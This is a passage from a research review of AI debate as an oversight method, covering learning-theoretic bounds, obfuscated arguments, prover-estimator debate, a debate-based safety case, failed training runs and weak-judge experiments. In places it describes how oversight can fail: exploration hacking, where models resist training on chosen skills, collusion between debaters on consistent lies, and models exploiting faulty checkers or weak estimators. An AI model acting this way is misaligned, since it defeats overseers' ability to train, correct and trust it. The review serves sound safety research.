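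If the responder opposes, only the right answer with the sound certificate survives. The proposer discards 1.5 other combinations on average before finding it. Some of these pair the right answer with the unsound certificate and so aren't mistakes, which leaves one expected mistake, however long the run.

The judge follows the same rule in both cases. After certificate B, its verdict reflects only the responder's reply, and when that reply copies the proposer's answer, the debaters learn nothing from the verdict beyond what they supplied. How much a debater can learn from a judge therefore depends partly on how the opponent argues.

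The problem can't be seen in the initial reward gap between right and wrong answers, which is 0.5 whether the responder agrees with the proposer or opposes it. If the proposer tries all four combinations equally often, the judge accepts all the right answers and half the wrong ones when the responder agrees. When the responder opposes, the judge accepts half the right answers and none of the wrong ones. With an agreeable responder, the proposer soon drops the only combination that loses. The judge accepts the three that remain, so the gap falls to zero while a third of the proposer's answers are wrong. A policy trained by gradient descent from equal starting probabilities would also end up divided equally among these three combinations. With an opposing responder, the gap grows to 1 as the proposer moves towards the sound certificate. Wrongful acceptances are therefore the more serious error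 here, because they can stop learning, which wrongful rejections only delay.

### Loss, regret and what training actually rewards

The usual theory of debate gives a responder no reason to challenge the proposer. It scores each debater by its *loss*, the number of rounds it loses, against the worst possible opponent. For a responder, that opponent is a proposer that happens to pick the right answer and a sound certificate every time. No reply beats this proposer, so every responder has a worst-case loss of T, the total number of rounds. A responder that agrees with everything therefore scores as well as any other.

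Lechner and colleagues therefore score the responder by its regret, which here means its losses minus the number of *irrefutable* rounds, where the proposer gave the right answer with certificates that no reply could overturn. When the proposer is trapped on a wrong answer, the agreeable responder loses T rounds that it could have won, so its regret is T, while the opposing responder's regret is zero. The proposer's regret equals its losses, because a proposer that made the right choices would never lose.

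The sum of the two debaters' regrets limits the number of mistakes. Exactly one debater loses each round, so their losses over T rounds add up to T. Subtracting the irrefutable rounds leaves the number of rounds that somebody could have refuted, which include every mistake. If both debaters can guarantee low regret, the proposer must therefore be right most of the time, which low worst-case loss does not guarantee.

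The distinction between loss and regret matters less for real training than the theory suggests. Reinforcement learning compares the replies that the responder tried against the proposer it faced, rather than preparing it for the worst possible opponent. When the responder replies only once, the proposer has already determined whether the round is irrefutable before that reply. Subtracting the irrefutable rounds then changes the score of every possible reply equally, so loss and regret favour the same replies. A responder in the trapped run that even once tried the opposing reply would win the round, and training would reinforce that reply. The critic in the DeepMind mathematics runs changed in this direction, from conceding often to conceding rarely.

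A responder could still stay in the trap if it never tries the refutation, perhaps because it seldom comes up with objections of the right kind. All the replies it samples lose, so their rewards are equal and it gets no gradient. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires that honest answers be the equilibrium of the game, and that debaters with realistic computing limits be able to reach that equilibrium during training. The trap is not an equilibrium, since the responder would gain by changing its reply, but a pair that doesn't explore could stay in it until training ends.

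### Opposed and cooperating debaters

Lechner and colleagues also ask whether the debaters need to be opponents. In their cooperative version, the two choose answers and certificates together to make as few mistakes as possible. The responder still raises objections, and picks the ones whose verdicts will be most informative. In the example above, the pair could test certificate A against both replies. If the verdict stays the same, A is sound and the verdict is the true answer. If it changes with the reply, B is sound, and a third round using B gives the true answer.

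A second example is meant to show that cooperation can succeed where opposition fails. It has one special question, e, and infinitely many numbered questions. The judge answers e correctly whatever anyone argues. The debaters know that the answer to every numbered question is 0, but each numbered question has two possible certificates, and a separate coin toss decides which one is sound. If the proposer picks the unsound one, the responder can change the verdict to 1.

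Cooperating debaters answer 0 to every numbered question and learn the answer to e from the first verdict on it, so they make at most one mistake. An opposed proposer may have to guess the sound certificate for a new numbered question every round. A competent responder then beats it half the time, so no proposer can guarantee a regret below T/2.

The proof in the appendix uses this low standard. Its proposer guesses the answer to e at random every time and never learns from the verdicts. It loses half the rounds in which e comes up, which is at most T/2, so it counts as optimal. If e comes up in every round, the proposer makes T/2 mistakes on average.

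This is weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that "learning is impossible when the debaters act adversarially to each other". The responder can't influence verdicts on e, so its opposition doesn't hide them from the proposer. A proposer that remembered the first verdict on e would make at most one mistake there, even with an opposing responder, and would be just as optimal by the worst-case standard. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also favour the right answer on e, because that answer always wins and the wrong one always loses. The example shows a flaw in worst-case regret as an objective. Because some questions are hopeless, a proposer can fail on the easy ones and still meet the standard.

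Opposition does have a drawback on the numbered questions. The proposer is right every time but loses half its rounds, so its reward understates its accuracy, whereas in the first example the reward overstated it.

### The debate learning dimension

Lechner and colleagues give the exact number of mistakes that cooperating debaters cannot avoid. They adapt a result from ordinary online learning, where a learner guesses a label for each question and then sees the right one. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) describes the classical version. It uses a branching tree of questions in which the next question depends on the last label, and every sequence of labels fits some rule the learner considers possible. An adversary can go down this tree and declare every guess wrong without contradicting itself. The *Littlestone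 dimension* is the greatest depth such a tree can have. In 1988 Nick Littlestone proved that it equals the lowest limit on mistakes that a learner without randomness can guarantee.

Debaters have a harder task because they never learn whether a guess was wrong. Two rules may both fit the verdicts so far but disagree about whether an earlier answer was a mistake. The tree for debate therefore has a branch for each combination of answer and transcript the debaters could produce in a round. The environment chooses the questions and the verdicts, and the verdicts along any path must fit at least one verifier in the class.

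At the end of a path q, let H_q be the set of rules for the true answers that still fit the verdicts. For each rule h in this set, m(h, q) is the number of answers along the path that h makes wrong. The debate learning dimension of a class of verifiers V, for debates with n exchanges, is

DLdim(V, n) = sup_𝒯 min_q max_h m(h, q)

Here the environment picks the tree 𝒯 that is worst for the debaters (sup, the supremum, is the maximum if there is one). The debaters pick the path q through it that minimizes their worst-case number of mistakes, and the true rule is then whichever h in H_q makes the most of their answers wrong. The dimension is exactly the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee without randomness. To achieve this, they tally past mistakes for every rule that is still possible and choose the move with the lowest worst-case total. That requires searching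 through all possible continuations, so the dimension is better understood as a measure of how hard a class of judges is to learn than as a training method.

In one of the paper's examples, there is a single question and a list of 4d certificates. Either the true answer is 0 and the judge always returns 0, or the true answer is 1 and the judge returns 1 only when one of the debaters uses a particular decisive certificate. The debaters can try two certificates per round, so they need 2d rounds to try them all. Until then they don't know the answer, and the best they can do is alternate between 0 and 1 and make d mistakes. The dimension is therefore d, even though there is only one yes-or-no fact to learn. A learner that saw true labels would know that fact after one round, so the Littlestone dimension is 1. The other mistakes happen because it is hard to get the judge to reveal the fact.

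### What a few wrong verdicts cost

So far the judge has always followed its own rule, but Lechner and colleagues next allow up to k wrong verdicts. In the example with the decisive certificate, suppose an adversary returns 0 the first k times somebody uses that certificate. The debaters then can't rule out any certificate until they have tried it k + 1 times. This takes 2d(k + 1) rounds, and if they keep alternating between answers, they make d(k + 1) mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that every strategy, including randomised ones, makes at least on the order of kd mistakes.

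With 200 certificates, d is 50. If every verdict is correct, the debaters make 50 mistakes in 100 rounds and then know the answer. If the adversary can falsify ten verdicts, they may need 1,100 rounds to learn it and make 550 mistakes. Half of their answers in those rounds are then wrong, although the adversary falsified fewer than 1% of the verdicts.

Wrong labels do much less harm in ordinary online learning. Filmus and colleagues prove that if the best rule in a class of Littlestone dimension L disagrees with k of the labels, an optimal randomised learner makes k mistakes plus a number of order √(kL) + L. For large k, its error rate approaches that of the labels. Filmus and colleagues count mistakes against the labels the learner saw, including the wrong ones, while Lechner and colleagues count them against the hidden truth, so the two results aren't perfectly comparable. But counting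 against the truth would add at most k mistakes, so k would still not be multiplied by the dimension.

For debate, the multiplication is the worst case, because Lechner and colleagues prove that cooperating debaters can always keep their expected mistakes to at most 16kd. The debaters run 4k copies of the optimal learner and give the majority's answer. In each round they choose one copy at random to pick the certificates, and only that copy receives the verdict. The k wrong verdicts can mislead at most k copies, so at least 3k copies receive only correct verdicts.

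Whenever the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those have never received a wrong verdict. The chance that the method picked one of them is at least one in four. Each copy can be picked while wrong at most d times before it receives a wrong verdict, so the method makes at most 4kd such picks in total. The majority is therefore wrong at most 16kd times on average. The method requires knowing k in advance.

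The adversary in the lower bound is unusually efficient because it sees the debaters' certificates before deciding whether to falsify the verdict, and it falsifies only the rare verdicts that carry information. A judge that flipped 1% of its verdicts at random would do far less damage in the same game, because the debaters could retest any certificate that produced a 1. A judge that consistently fails to recognise the decisive kind of argument is closer to the adversary, except that its errors don't run out after k rounds.

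Random errors can still do more harm in debate than in ordinary learning. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, every question has the same answer, and on each question three of the four possible pairs of certificates produce the right verdict. Debaters who choose certificates at random and answer with the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. Suppose that in a third of the rounds, chosen at random in advance, the judge returns the wrong answer whatever the debaters send. The chance of a correct verdict is then 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the debaters can never do better than chance. If an ordinary learner saw the true labels with a third of them flipped, two thirds would still be right and the majority would soon reveal the answer. Debate tolerates fewer random errors because misleading arguments already make a quarter of the verdicts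 wrong.

The lower bounds on mistakes also apply to debaters that oppose each other, since their two strategies together form a joint strategy. The upper bound of 16kd holds only for debaters that cooperate.

### What the model leaves out

These are worst-case results, and the examples are built to be difficult. In the one with numbered questions, learning the sound certificate for one question reveals nothing about the next. Real judges are more consistent across questions. If a worked calculation persuades a model judge on one problem, another will probably persuade it on the next, so debaters should learn which arguments it accepts faster than the bounds imply, including the bad arguments it accepts by mistake.

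The judge also returns only 0 or 1. If it reported its confidence, that confidence might be lower after certificate B than after certificate A, and the debaters could notice that its verdict depended on trusting the responder.

A more serious limitation is that the model defines the true answer as whatever verdict the proposer can force from the judge when the judge applies its rule correctly. If a real judge holds a false belief that no argument can shift, that belief counts as true in the model. The k wrong verdicts represent occasional lapses, so the theory doesn't cover a judge that is permanently wrong about some questions.

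Lechner and colleagues conclude that training cooperating debaters is promising and underexplored. However, it is hard to find a reward that would produce the cooperation they describe. Their cooperating debaters minimise mistakes, which by assumption neither the debaters nor the judge can observe, and a developer without an answer key can reward only verdicts. Rewarding both debaters whenever the judge accepts the answer would produce the agreeable responder of the first example. In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because, without a prior definition of honesty, the two could collude on lies that sound consistent. They made debate adversarial so that it would not require debaters whose goal is to tell the truth.

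Cooperation could still suit a developer who trusts a model's aims and doubts only its knowledge, but that trust assumes away much of the problem debate was meant to solve. For adversarial training, the cooperative results are mainly useful as a lower limit on the number of mistakes. If two debaters cooperating to reach the truth need d mistakes to learn a class of judges, two debaters competing to win can't guarantee fewer without randomness.

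## What happened when a prover was trained by questioning a weak estimator?

In Lechner and colleagues' model, every wrong answer has a refutation, and the debaters only have to learn that the judge accepts it. But real arguments can be so long that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere and neither can find it. Knowing the judge well doesn't help then, because they have no refutation to present.

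### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe running into this problem in 2020, when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. On physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

A simple illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The honest debater says it has smaller factors and cites a fast test that can show this without finding them. The dishonest debater says it has none and offers two subclaims: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. At least one subclaim must be false, but saying which would be a step towards factoring the number, and no published method can factor it in a feasible time. The dishonest debater can then split either range again, and the honest debater can only guess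 where to look.

Suppose each claim in an argument splits into ten subclaims, four levels deep, and one claim at the bottom is false. An opponent that picks subclaims at random reaches the false one in one debate out of 10,000. The reward gap between honest and dishonest answers is then too small to train on.

The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. A partial breakdown of Barnes and Christiano's honest argument about icebergs already had more than 20 steps. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. An expert may also know the answer by instinct, from having seen many examples. The argument written out for a layperson then has a different structure from the expert's own reasoning, so the expertise doesn't help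 to find a flaw in it.

Barnes and Christiano also give a rough method for building such arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for that subclaim and repeats the process. Eventually it has either a true claim to defend or enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

### Asking for probabilities instead of refutations

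*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, gives the second debater, called the estimator, an easier job than finding the flaw. The estimator only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true.

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability comes out yes or no, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
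2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, taking the outcomes of the earlier ones as given. A random draw with that probability makes the subclaim true or false for the rest of the round.
4. A fixed rule combines these outcomes into a value for the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If the prover said "too low", it earns this value minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the reverse, and if it said "about right", it earns nothing.
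5. The prover picks one subclaim to examine next, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judgment of the remaining claim replaces the combined value.

The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. Rewards grow by a fixed factor each round, so the last round counts most.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9. The prover says this is too high and splits the claim into three subclaims, any two of which would establish it. The estimator gives each subclaim 0.5. The chance that at least two are true is also 0.5, which is 0.4 below the earlier estimate. On average, the prover earns 0.4 times the weight of the round. It would have lost the same amount if it had said "too low".

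The prover gains much less from an obfuscated argument. Suppose it defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator assigns the first subclaim a probability of 0.9. If that subclaim is drawn as true, the estimator assigns 8/9 to the second, then 7/8 to the third, and so on down to 0 for the tenth. The product of these probabilities is 0, which matches the estimator's judgment that the whole claim is false, so the prover can't point to an inconsistency. If the prover then challenges the 0.9 for one subclaim as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average gain of zero.

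### What the theorems require

An honest prover also has to be able to beat a dishonest estimator. An estimator that lies about the first claim must eventually either contradict itself between two rounds or disagree with the final human judgment. Because the rewards grow, the prover's gain at that point outweighs its earlier losses.

This works only if small errors on the subclaims can't hide a large error on the claim above them. *Stability* measures how much the small errors can add up. A breakdown is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in each of the estimator's probabilities can make the combined value wrong with a probability of at most ρε. When a true claim needs all nine of its subclaims, ρ is 9, because the nine errors can add up. ρ falls to 1.8 if the claim needs only a majority of nine true subclaims, because five of them have to fail together.

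A July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which corrects an error in the original main theorem, gives two bounds on the prover's average reward in a debate with d levels of subclaims. An honest prover that knows the answer to every subclaim can guarantee an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If a prover is right on a share P of questions, some estimator can limit its average reward to about P/ρ^(d+1), however the prover argues.

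The difference in reward between a prover that is always right and one that is always wrong is therefore about 1/ρ^(d+1). With four levels, this is about 0.05 if each claim needs a majority of nine subclaims and about 0.00002 if each needs all nine. The last round alone can raise or lower the prover's reward by up to 1, so even 0.05 is a small signal.

The guarantee for training requires play close to a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then gives its best reply. In the example with majorities, the proof guarantees an error rate below 10% only if neither model could gain more than about 0.001 by changing its strategy. The paper therefore recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always trains against an estimator near its best reply.

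The protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without it, a prover still gains nothing by being dishonest, but one that knows the right answer may have no way to win with that answer. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Beth Barnes objected that the condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step. In Barnes's view, the protocol doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments, because the difficulty was always to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that stable arguments exist when a claim has enough independent evidence, but they leave open how often real questions have them.

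Two other conditions matter more for a weak estimator. The proof builds a good estimator step by step to show that one exists, but nobody could run this procedure because each step needs the true answers. The number of times this estimator calls on the prover's abilities also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. Irving also explained in the same discussion that the two models need similar knowledge. A much stronger prover can make arguments that the estimator has no defence against. So a limited judge can use the protocol to supervise two strong models, but a weak estimator can't use it to supervise a strong prover.

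### Exploration and human input

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, UK AISI sketched one for an AI researcher working inside an isolated data centre, with prover–estimator debate as the training method. The argument is that training reaches an approximate equilibrium, that the model makes few mistakes at that equilibrium, that continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and that a few mistakes can't cause a disaster in that setting.

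The first part fails if a model deliberately avoids strategies that would earn high rewards, so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, fine-tuned models to do this, and the models resisted training on selected skills while performing well on related tasks. UK AISI therefore asks for evidence that the debaters haven't left better strategies untried, but doesn't yet know how to get it.

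One of its suggestions is to hold the prover fixed and keep training the estimator. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. But the reward would also stay steady if the estimator were too weak to learn, so the test needs an estimator that is known to improve with training.

The second part of the argument depends on the human judgments in the last round. UK AISI expects random errors to average out over training and worries mainly about systematic ones, such as shared biases. But in Lechner and colleagues' example, random errors in a third of the rounds left debaters no better than chance, which suggests that even random errors have to be fairly rare. In practice, a model would imitate the human judges and could introduce errors of its own. The protocol also has a loophole: because people judge only the last claim, a prover could use the same word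 in different senses in different subclaims without anyone noticing. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concludes that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

### An estimator that says the same thing every time

The *Brier score* is the usual measure of how good a set of probabilities is. It is the average squared difference between each probability and its outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The table compares three estimators when 80% of the subclaims are true.

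| Estimator | Brier score | Error on true subclaims | Error on false subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always says 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Says 0.6 if true, 0.4 if false | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first estimator is wrong by the same amount everywhere, so the prover gains nothing by choosing which claim to press. Suppose every claim needs a majority of its three subclaims. The estimator assigns 0.5 to every claim, so its estimates are consistent from round to round and give the prover no reward. In the last round, a prover that knows whether the remaining claim is true gets a reward of 0.5, whichever claim it is. The opening draw also has even odds. The prover's average reward is therefore the same whether its original answer was right or wrong, which makes the reward gap zero.

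This isn't an equilibrium, because the estimator loses 0.5 in the last round of every debate and could do better by telling the subclaims apart. Whether it leaves this state depends on whether it can learn to distinguish them.

The second estimator has a much better Brier score than the first but is no more informative, because it has learned only how often subclaims are true, not which ones. The third has the same score as the second, yet it ranks every true subclaim above every false one. A falling Brier score therefore doesn't prove that an estimator has become better at telling true subclaims from false ones.

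An estimator that always outputs 0.8 can also reward the wrong behaviour. Pressing a false subclaim in the last round earns the prover 0.8, compared with 0.2 for pressing a true one. A prover could therefore earn a higher reward by adding a false subclaim to a sound argument and then exposing it.

But giving every subclaim the same probability is sometimes correct. When neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which of ten subclaims is false, 0.9 for each is the best available estimate, and it protects the estimator from obfuscation. The estimator fails only when it can't tell the subclaims apart but the prover can.

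### Training two small models to play

Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator together in *When Debate Fails*, which they describe as the first complete test of the protocol with reinforcement learning. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct.

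The two debaters, a prover and an estimator, both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, but were trained as separate copies. The prover broke the claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose one to break down further. Once a claim was simple enough, a stronger model acted as the oracle and checked it. Guan and Hou used GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 for this and took a majority vote over several checks.

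Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates on each question. The estimator was updated every iteration to lower its Brier score against the oracle's labels. The prover was updated every fifth iteration by GRPO, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The prover was rewarded for exposing subclaims the estimator got wrong and for reaching correct final answers.

For comparison, Guan and Hou ran debates on 300 held-out questions without updating either model. The Brier scores varied widely. A few were zero, but only because the estimator failed to give a valid probability and so produced no score.

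As training went on, the estimator's Brier score no longer rose as high as some of its early peaks, but it didn't improve steadily. The estimator's accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, stayed in a narrow band around 0.6. Guan and Hou don't say what share of the subclaims was true. If it was 60%, an estimator that called every subclaim true would have been just as accurate.

The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. Its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far its output probabilities had moved, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou conclude that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

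In the original protocol, a prover can avoid a negative average reward by saying "about right" in every round, since each of those rounds gives zero reward and the opening reward is never negative. The trained prover's reward was negative, so either it hadn't learned even this simple strategy, or the strategy doesn't prevent losses under Guan and Hou's reward rule.

Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters were also trained for more iterations than the first model, but the Brier scores still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The larger model took four days to train for 120 iterations.

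In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's first subclaim didn't properly represent the original claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator rated every subclaim near 0.5, even though it had the passage in its prompt. Against such an estimator, a prover that guesses "too high" or "too low" at random wins 0.5 about as often as it loses 0.5, which would explain an average near zero.

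Guan and Hou's abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapse into uninformative equilibria. Play was certainly uninformative, but "collapse" implies that it got worse during training. The KL divergence stayed flat, which suggests that the prover barely changed and so didn't learn to exploit the estimator.

### Is the mismatch structural?

Guan and Hou blame the failures on a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way gradient-based training works, and call them "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". But in their limitations section, they say that the small models, shallow debates and lack of supervision over the breakdowns probably contributed to the result.

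The most obvious problem is how little the prover was trained. It was updated once every five iterations, so it received at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, or 24 in the 8-billion-parameter run if that run followed the same schedule. By comparison, Rad and colleagues' programming runs lasted 1,410 steps, and Egashira and colleagues' small models took about 50 steps to learn to exploit a faulty checker. Even with a good estimator, a prover might have changed little after 20 updates, particularly with a penalty for drifting.

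Guan and Hou describe a baseline that would help separate these explanations, but they report no results for it. In this baseline, a single model learns from a reward of 1 for each correct answer. If that model had also failed to improve on the same budget, the budget would be the likely cause, but their explanation would be much stronger if it had improved while the prover didn't. They also give no final-answer accuracy for the trained prover, so the results don't show whether debate made its answers better or worse.

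The experiment also changed the game.

| | Original protocol | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator's reward | The negative of the prover's | Brier score against oracle labels |
| Prover's reward | Predicting the direction of the estimator's errors | Exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers |
| Use of outside judgment | For the last claim only | For labels on the subclaims along the path |

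Guan and Hou call the estimator a trusted agent and train it for calibration because the theory expects it to be truthful. In the original protocol, the estimator is a player that tries to keep the prover's reward low, and its truthfulness is supposed to result from the game. Nobody has to trust it, and the guarantee for an honest prover holds whatever the estimator does.

For a single subclaim, training on the Brier score and training in the game favour the same answer. If neither model can do better than a 70% estimate that a subclaim is true, answering 0.7 gives the best expected Brier score and also leaves the prover nothing to exploit. But the Brier score counts errors on all the labelled subclaims equally, while the game penalises an estimator most for errors that the prover can find and exploit. Guan and Hou's estimator was therefore trained with less emphasis on those errors.

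Direct labels should have made the estimator's task easier than it is in the original game, so its failure to improve needs another explanation. The labels may have been uninformative. The oracle checked the claim at the end of the path, and its verdict determined the labels for the subclaims above it. When the last claim has little to do with the ones above it, as in the published transcript, those labels carry almost no information about whether the higher subclaims are true. If about half of such labels are "true", the estimator gets its best Brier score by answering 0.5 every time. An estimator near 0.5 could therefore be responding correctly to useless labels, or it could have learned nothing. Guan and Hou describe the rewards as noisy and only weakly correlated with correctness.

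Some departure from the protocol was reasonable, since Brown-Cohen and Irving had warned that implementing it exactly as written might be too restrictive for a working training method. Guan and Hou followed their advice to update the estimator more often than the prover. The extra updates were meant to keep the estimator close to its best reply, but it never clearly improved. The prover's few updates therefore all came from debates against an opponent far from the one in the theorem.

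The general worry about incentives and optimisation is still sound, because the theorem proves that a suitable estimator exists without giving a way to train one, and the reward difference between honest and dishonest provers can be tiny. But these points come from the theory, and Guan and Hou's runs add little evidence for them. The runs show more directly that a prover gets no useful training signal when the estimator can't judge its subclaims and the subclaims aren't coherent.

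No other group appears to have published a replication with larger models. Guan and Hou propose building up to one in stages. They would first check that the oracle gives consistent labels and that the breakdowns make sense, then train the estimator on its own until its Brier score improves on new subclaims. They would then train a prover against the estimator, keeping the estimator frozen at first. They leave obfuscated arguments until last. Their debates were too shallow to produce the long chains of subclaims in which such arguments arise, so the protocol has not yet been tested in training on the problem it was designed to solve.

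## When does a critic tell a weak judge something it can use?

In Guan and Hou's published transcript, the prover's subclaims had so little to do with the original claim that even a good estimator would have gained little from them. But even a relevant argument doesn't help if the judge can't use it. Researchers have mostly studied when a judge can use an argument by keeping the models fixed and changing what the judge sees.

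### When the judge can't see the text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The models could read the story but the judge couldn't. Without help, a GPT-4-Turbo judge picked the right answer 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It reached 54% after hearing a single consultant, who defended the right answer in half the cases, and 76% after a debate. Human judges also did best with debate, at 88%.

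The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked every quotation that matched the text exactly. Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only the marked ones. A verified quotation is easy to use because it supplies a fact the judge lacks, and the program has already checked that it appears in the story. Suppose the question is whether a captain knew that the ship was damaged. A debater who quotes the captain ordering repairs has almost settled the matter, and the judge can see why just by reading the quotation. The opponent can look for a better quotation but can't invent one. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up another version of the story.

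Even so, debate was a poor substitute for the story itself. A judge that could read it was right 92.5% of the time.

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues hid an article from the judge in three of its nine tasks. On those tasks, most judges again did better with debate than unaided, but worse than when they could read the article. On mathematics, logic and knowledge questions with nothing hidden, the effect of debate depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 gained a little, and Gemini Pro 1.0 did not gain significantly. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate than on its own, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself.

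When nothing is hidden from the judge, a critic can only point to where an answer fails, because it has no missing facts to supply. The judge then has to recognise the failure using its own abilities.

In one of the 2024 comparisons, when a consultant chose which answer to defend, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices, so a consultant trained on their judgments would get about the same reward for either. When an opponent argued the other side, judges accepted right answers slightly less often and wrong answers much less often.

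Both teams also tried an easy approximation to training, sampling several arguments and keeping the most persuasive. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the selection helped debaters with the right answer more than those with the wrong one. In consultancy, it helped consultants with the wrong answer more, and accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller benefit from stronger debaters, and no clear trend on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge.

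In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results for newer models on code and puzzles. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons. In one coding setup, two models each wrote a program, and the judge accepted 90% of the wrong ones after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the programs. Their explanation was that a judge who watches two confident speakers answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

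They later put much of the blame on faulty software tests. One task defined a range of dates as including both its first and last day, so 1 to 10 January is ten days, but the test accepted only nine. The scoring therefore marked a judge wrong for accepting a program that counted ten. Faulty tests can't explain everything, however, because a GPT-5-nano judge was right less often with a proposer and critic (72.6%) than with a consultant (78.0%) on puzzles where an answer only has to match a fixed grid. Debate came out ahead only when the debaters picked the best of four drafts of each speech.

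### Five pairings of debater and judge

In their May 2026 paper, Elasky and colleagues chose 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which have more reliable answer keys. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. In debate, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave its reasons, and then both sides made two rounds of speeches. The baseline was open consultancy, which had no critic.

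The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the judge's scores on correct and incorrect answers. The score for correct answers is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are correct and the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, so it is low if either share is low. The score for incorrect answers is calculated the same way from the judge's rejections. The judge in the earlier example, which accepted every answer when 70 out of 100 were correct, would have a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

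| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

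The gain on the larger Qwen pairing depends on the instructions to the judge. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself, which sometimes led it to invent bugs. For example, it rejected one correct program for overwriting the last item in a list, although the previous line made that impossible. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved much more than debate, so the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the safer estimate, so they report a range of gains of 7 to 16 points.

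On code, giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing and made the smaller pairing worse, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gains there.

The measured benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. In June, the same researchers added three mathematics pairings in a rewritten post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), and counted gains over consultancy in five of eight pairings. One of the new gains was for gpt-oss, whose judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the answer. The consultant's defence had misled the judge, and adding a critic only brought the score back to roughly its answer-only level.

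### The critic has to be better than the judge

A critic tended to help when it classified answers more accurately than the judge did from the answer alone. This predicted gains better than whether the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them. Models usually are, and this was true in all five pairings, including the two that gained nothing.

Macro-F1 is a slightly awkward way to show this because, as a commenter on the post objected, it favours judges that accept and reject in similar numbers, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect explained only about one point of the difference on the larger Qwen coding pairing. The reward gap avoids the problem because it is zero for any judge that guesses. The approximate gaps below follow from the error rates in the May paper. The critic's gap is how much more often the critic agrees with a correct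 answer than with an incorrect one.

| Debater and judge | Critic | Judge, answer only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
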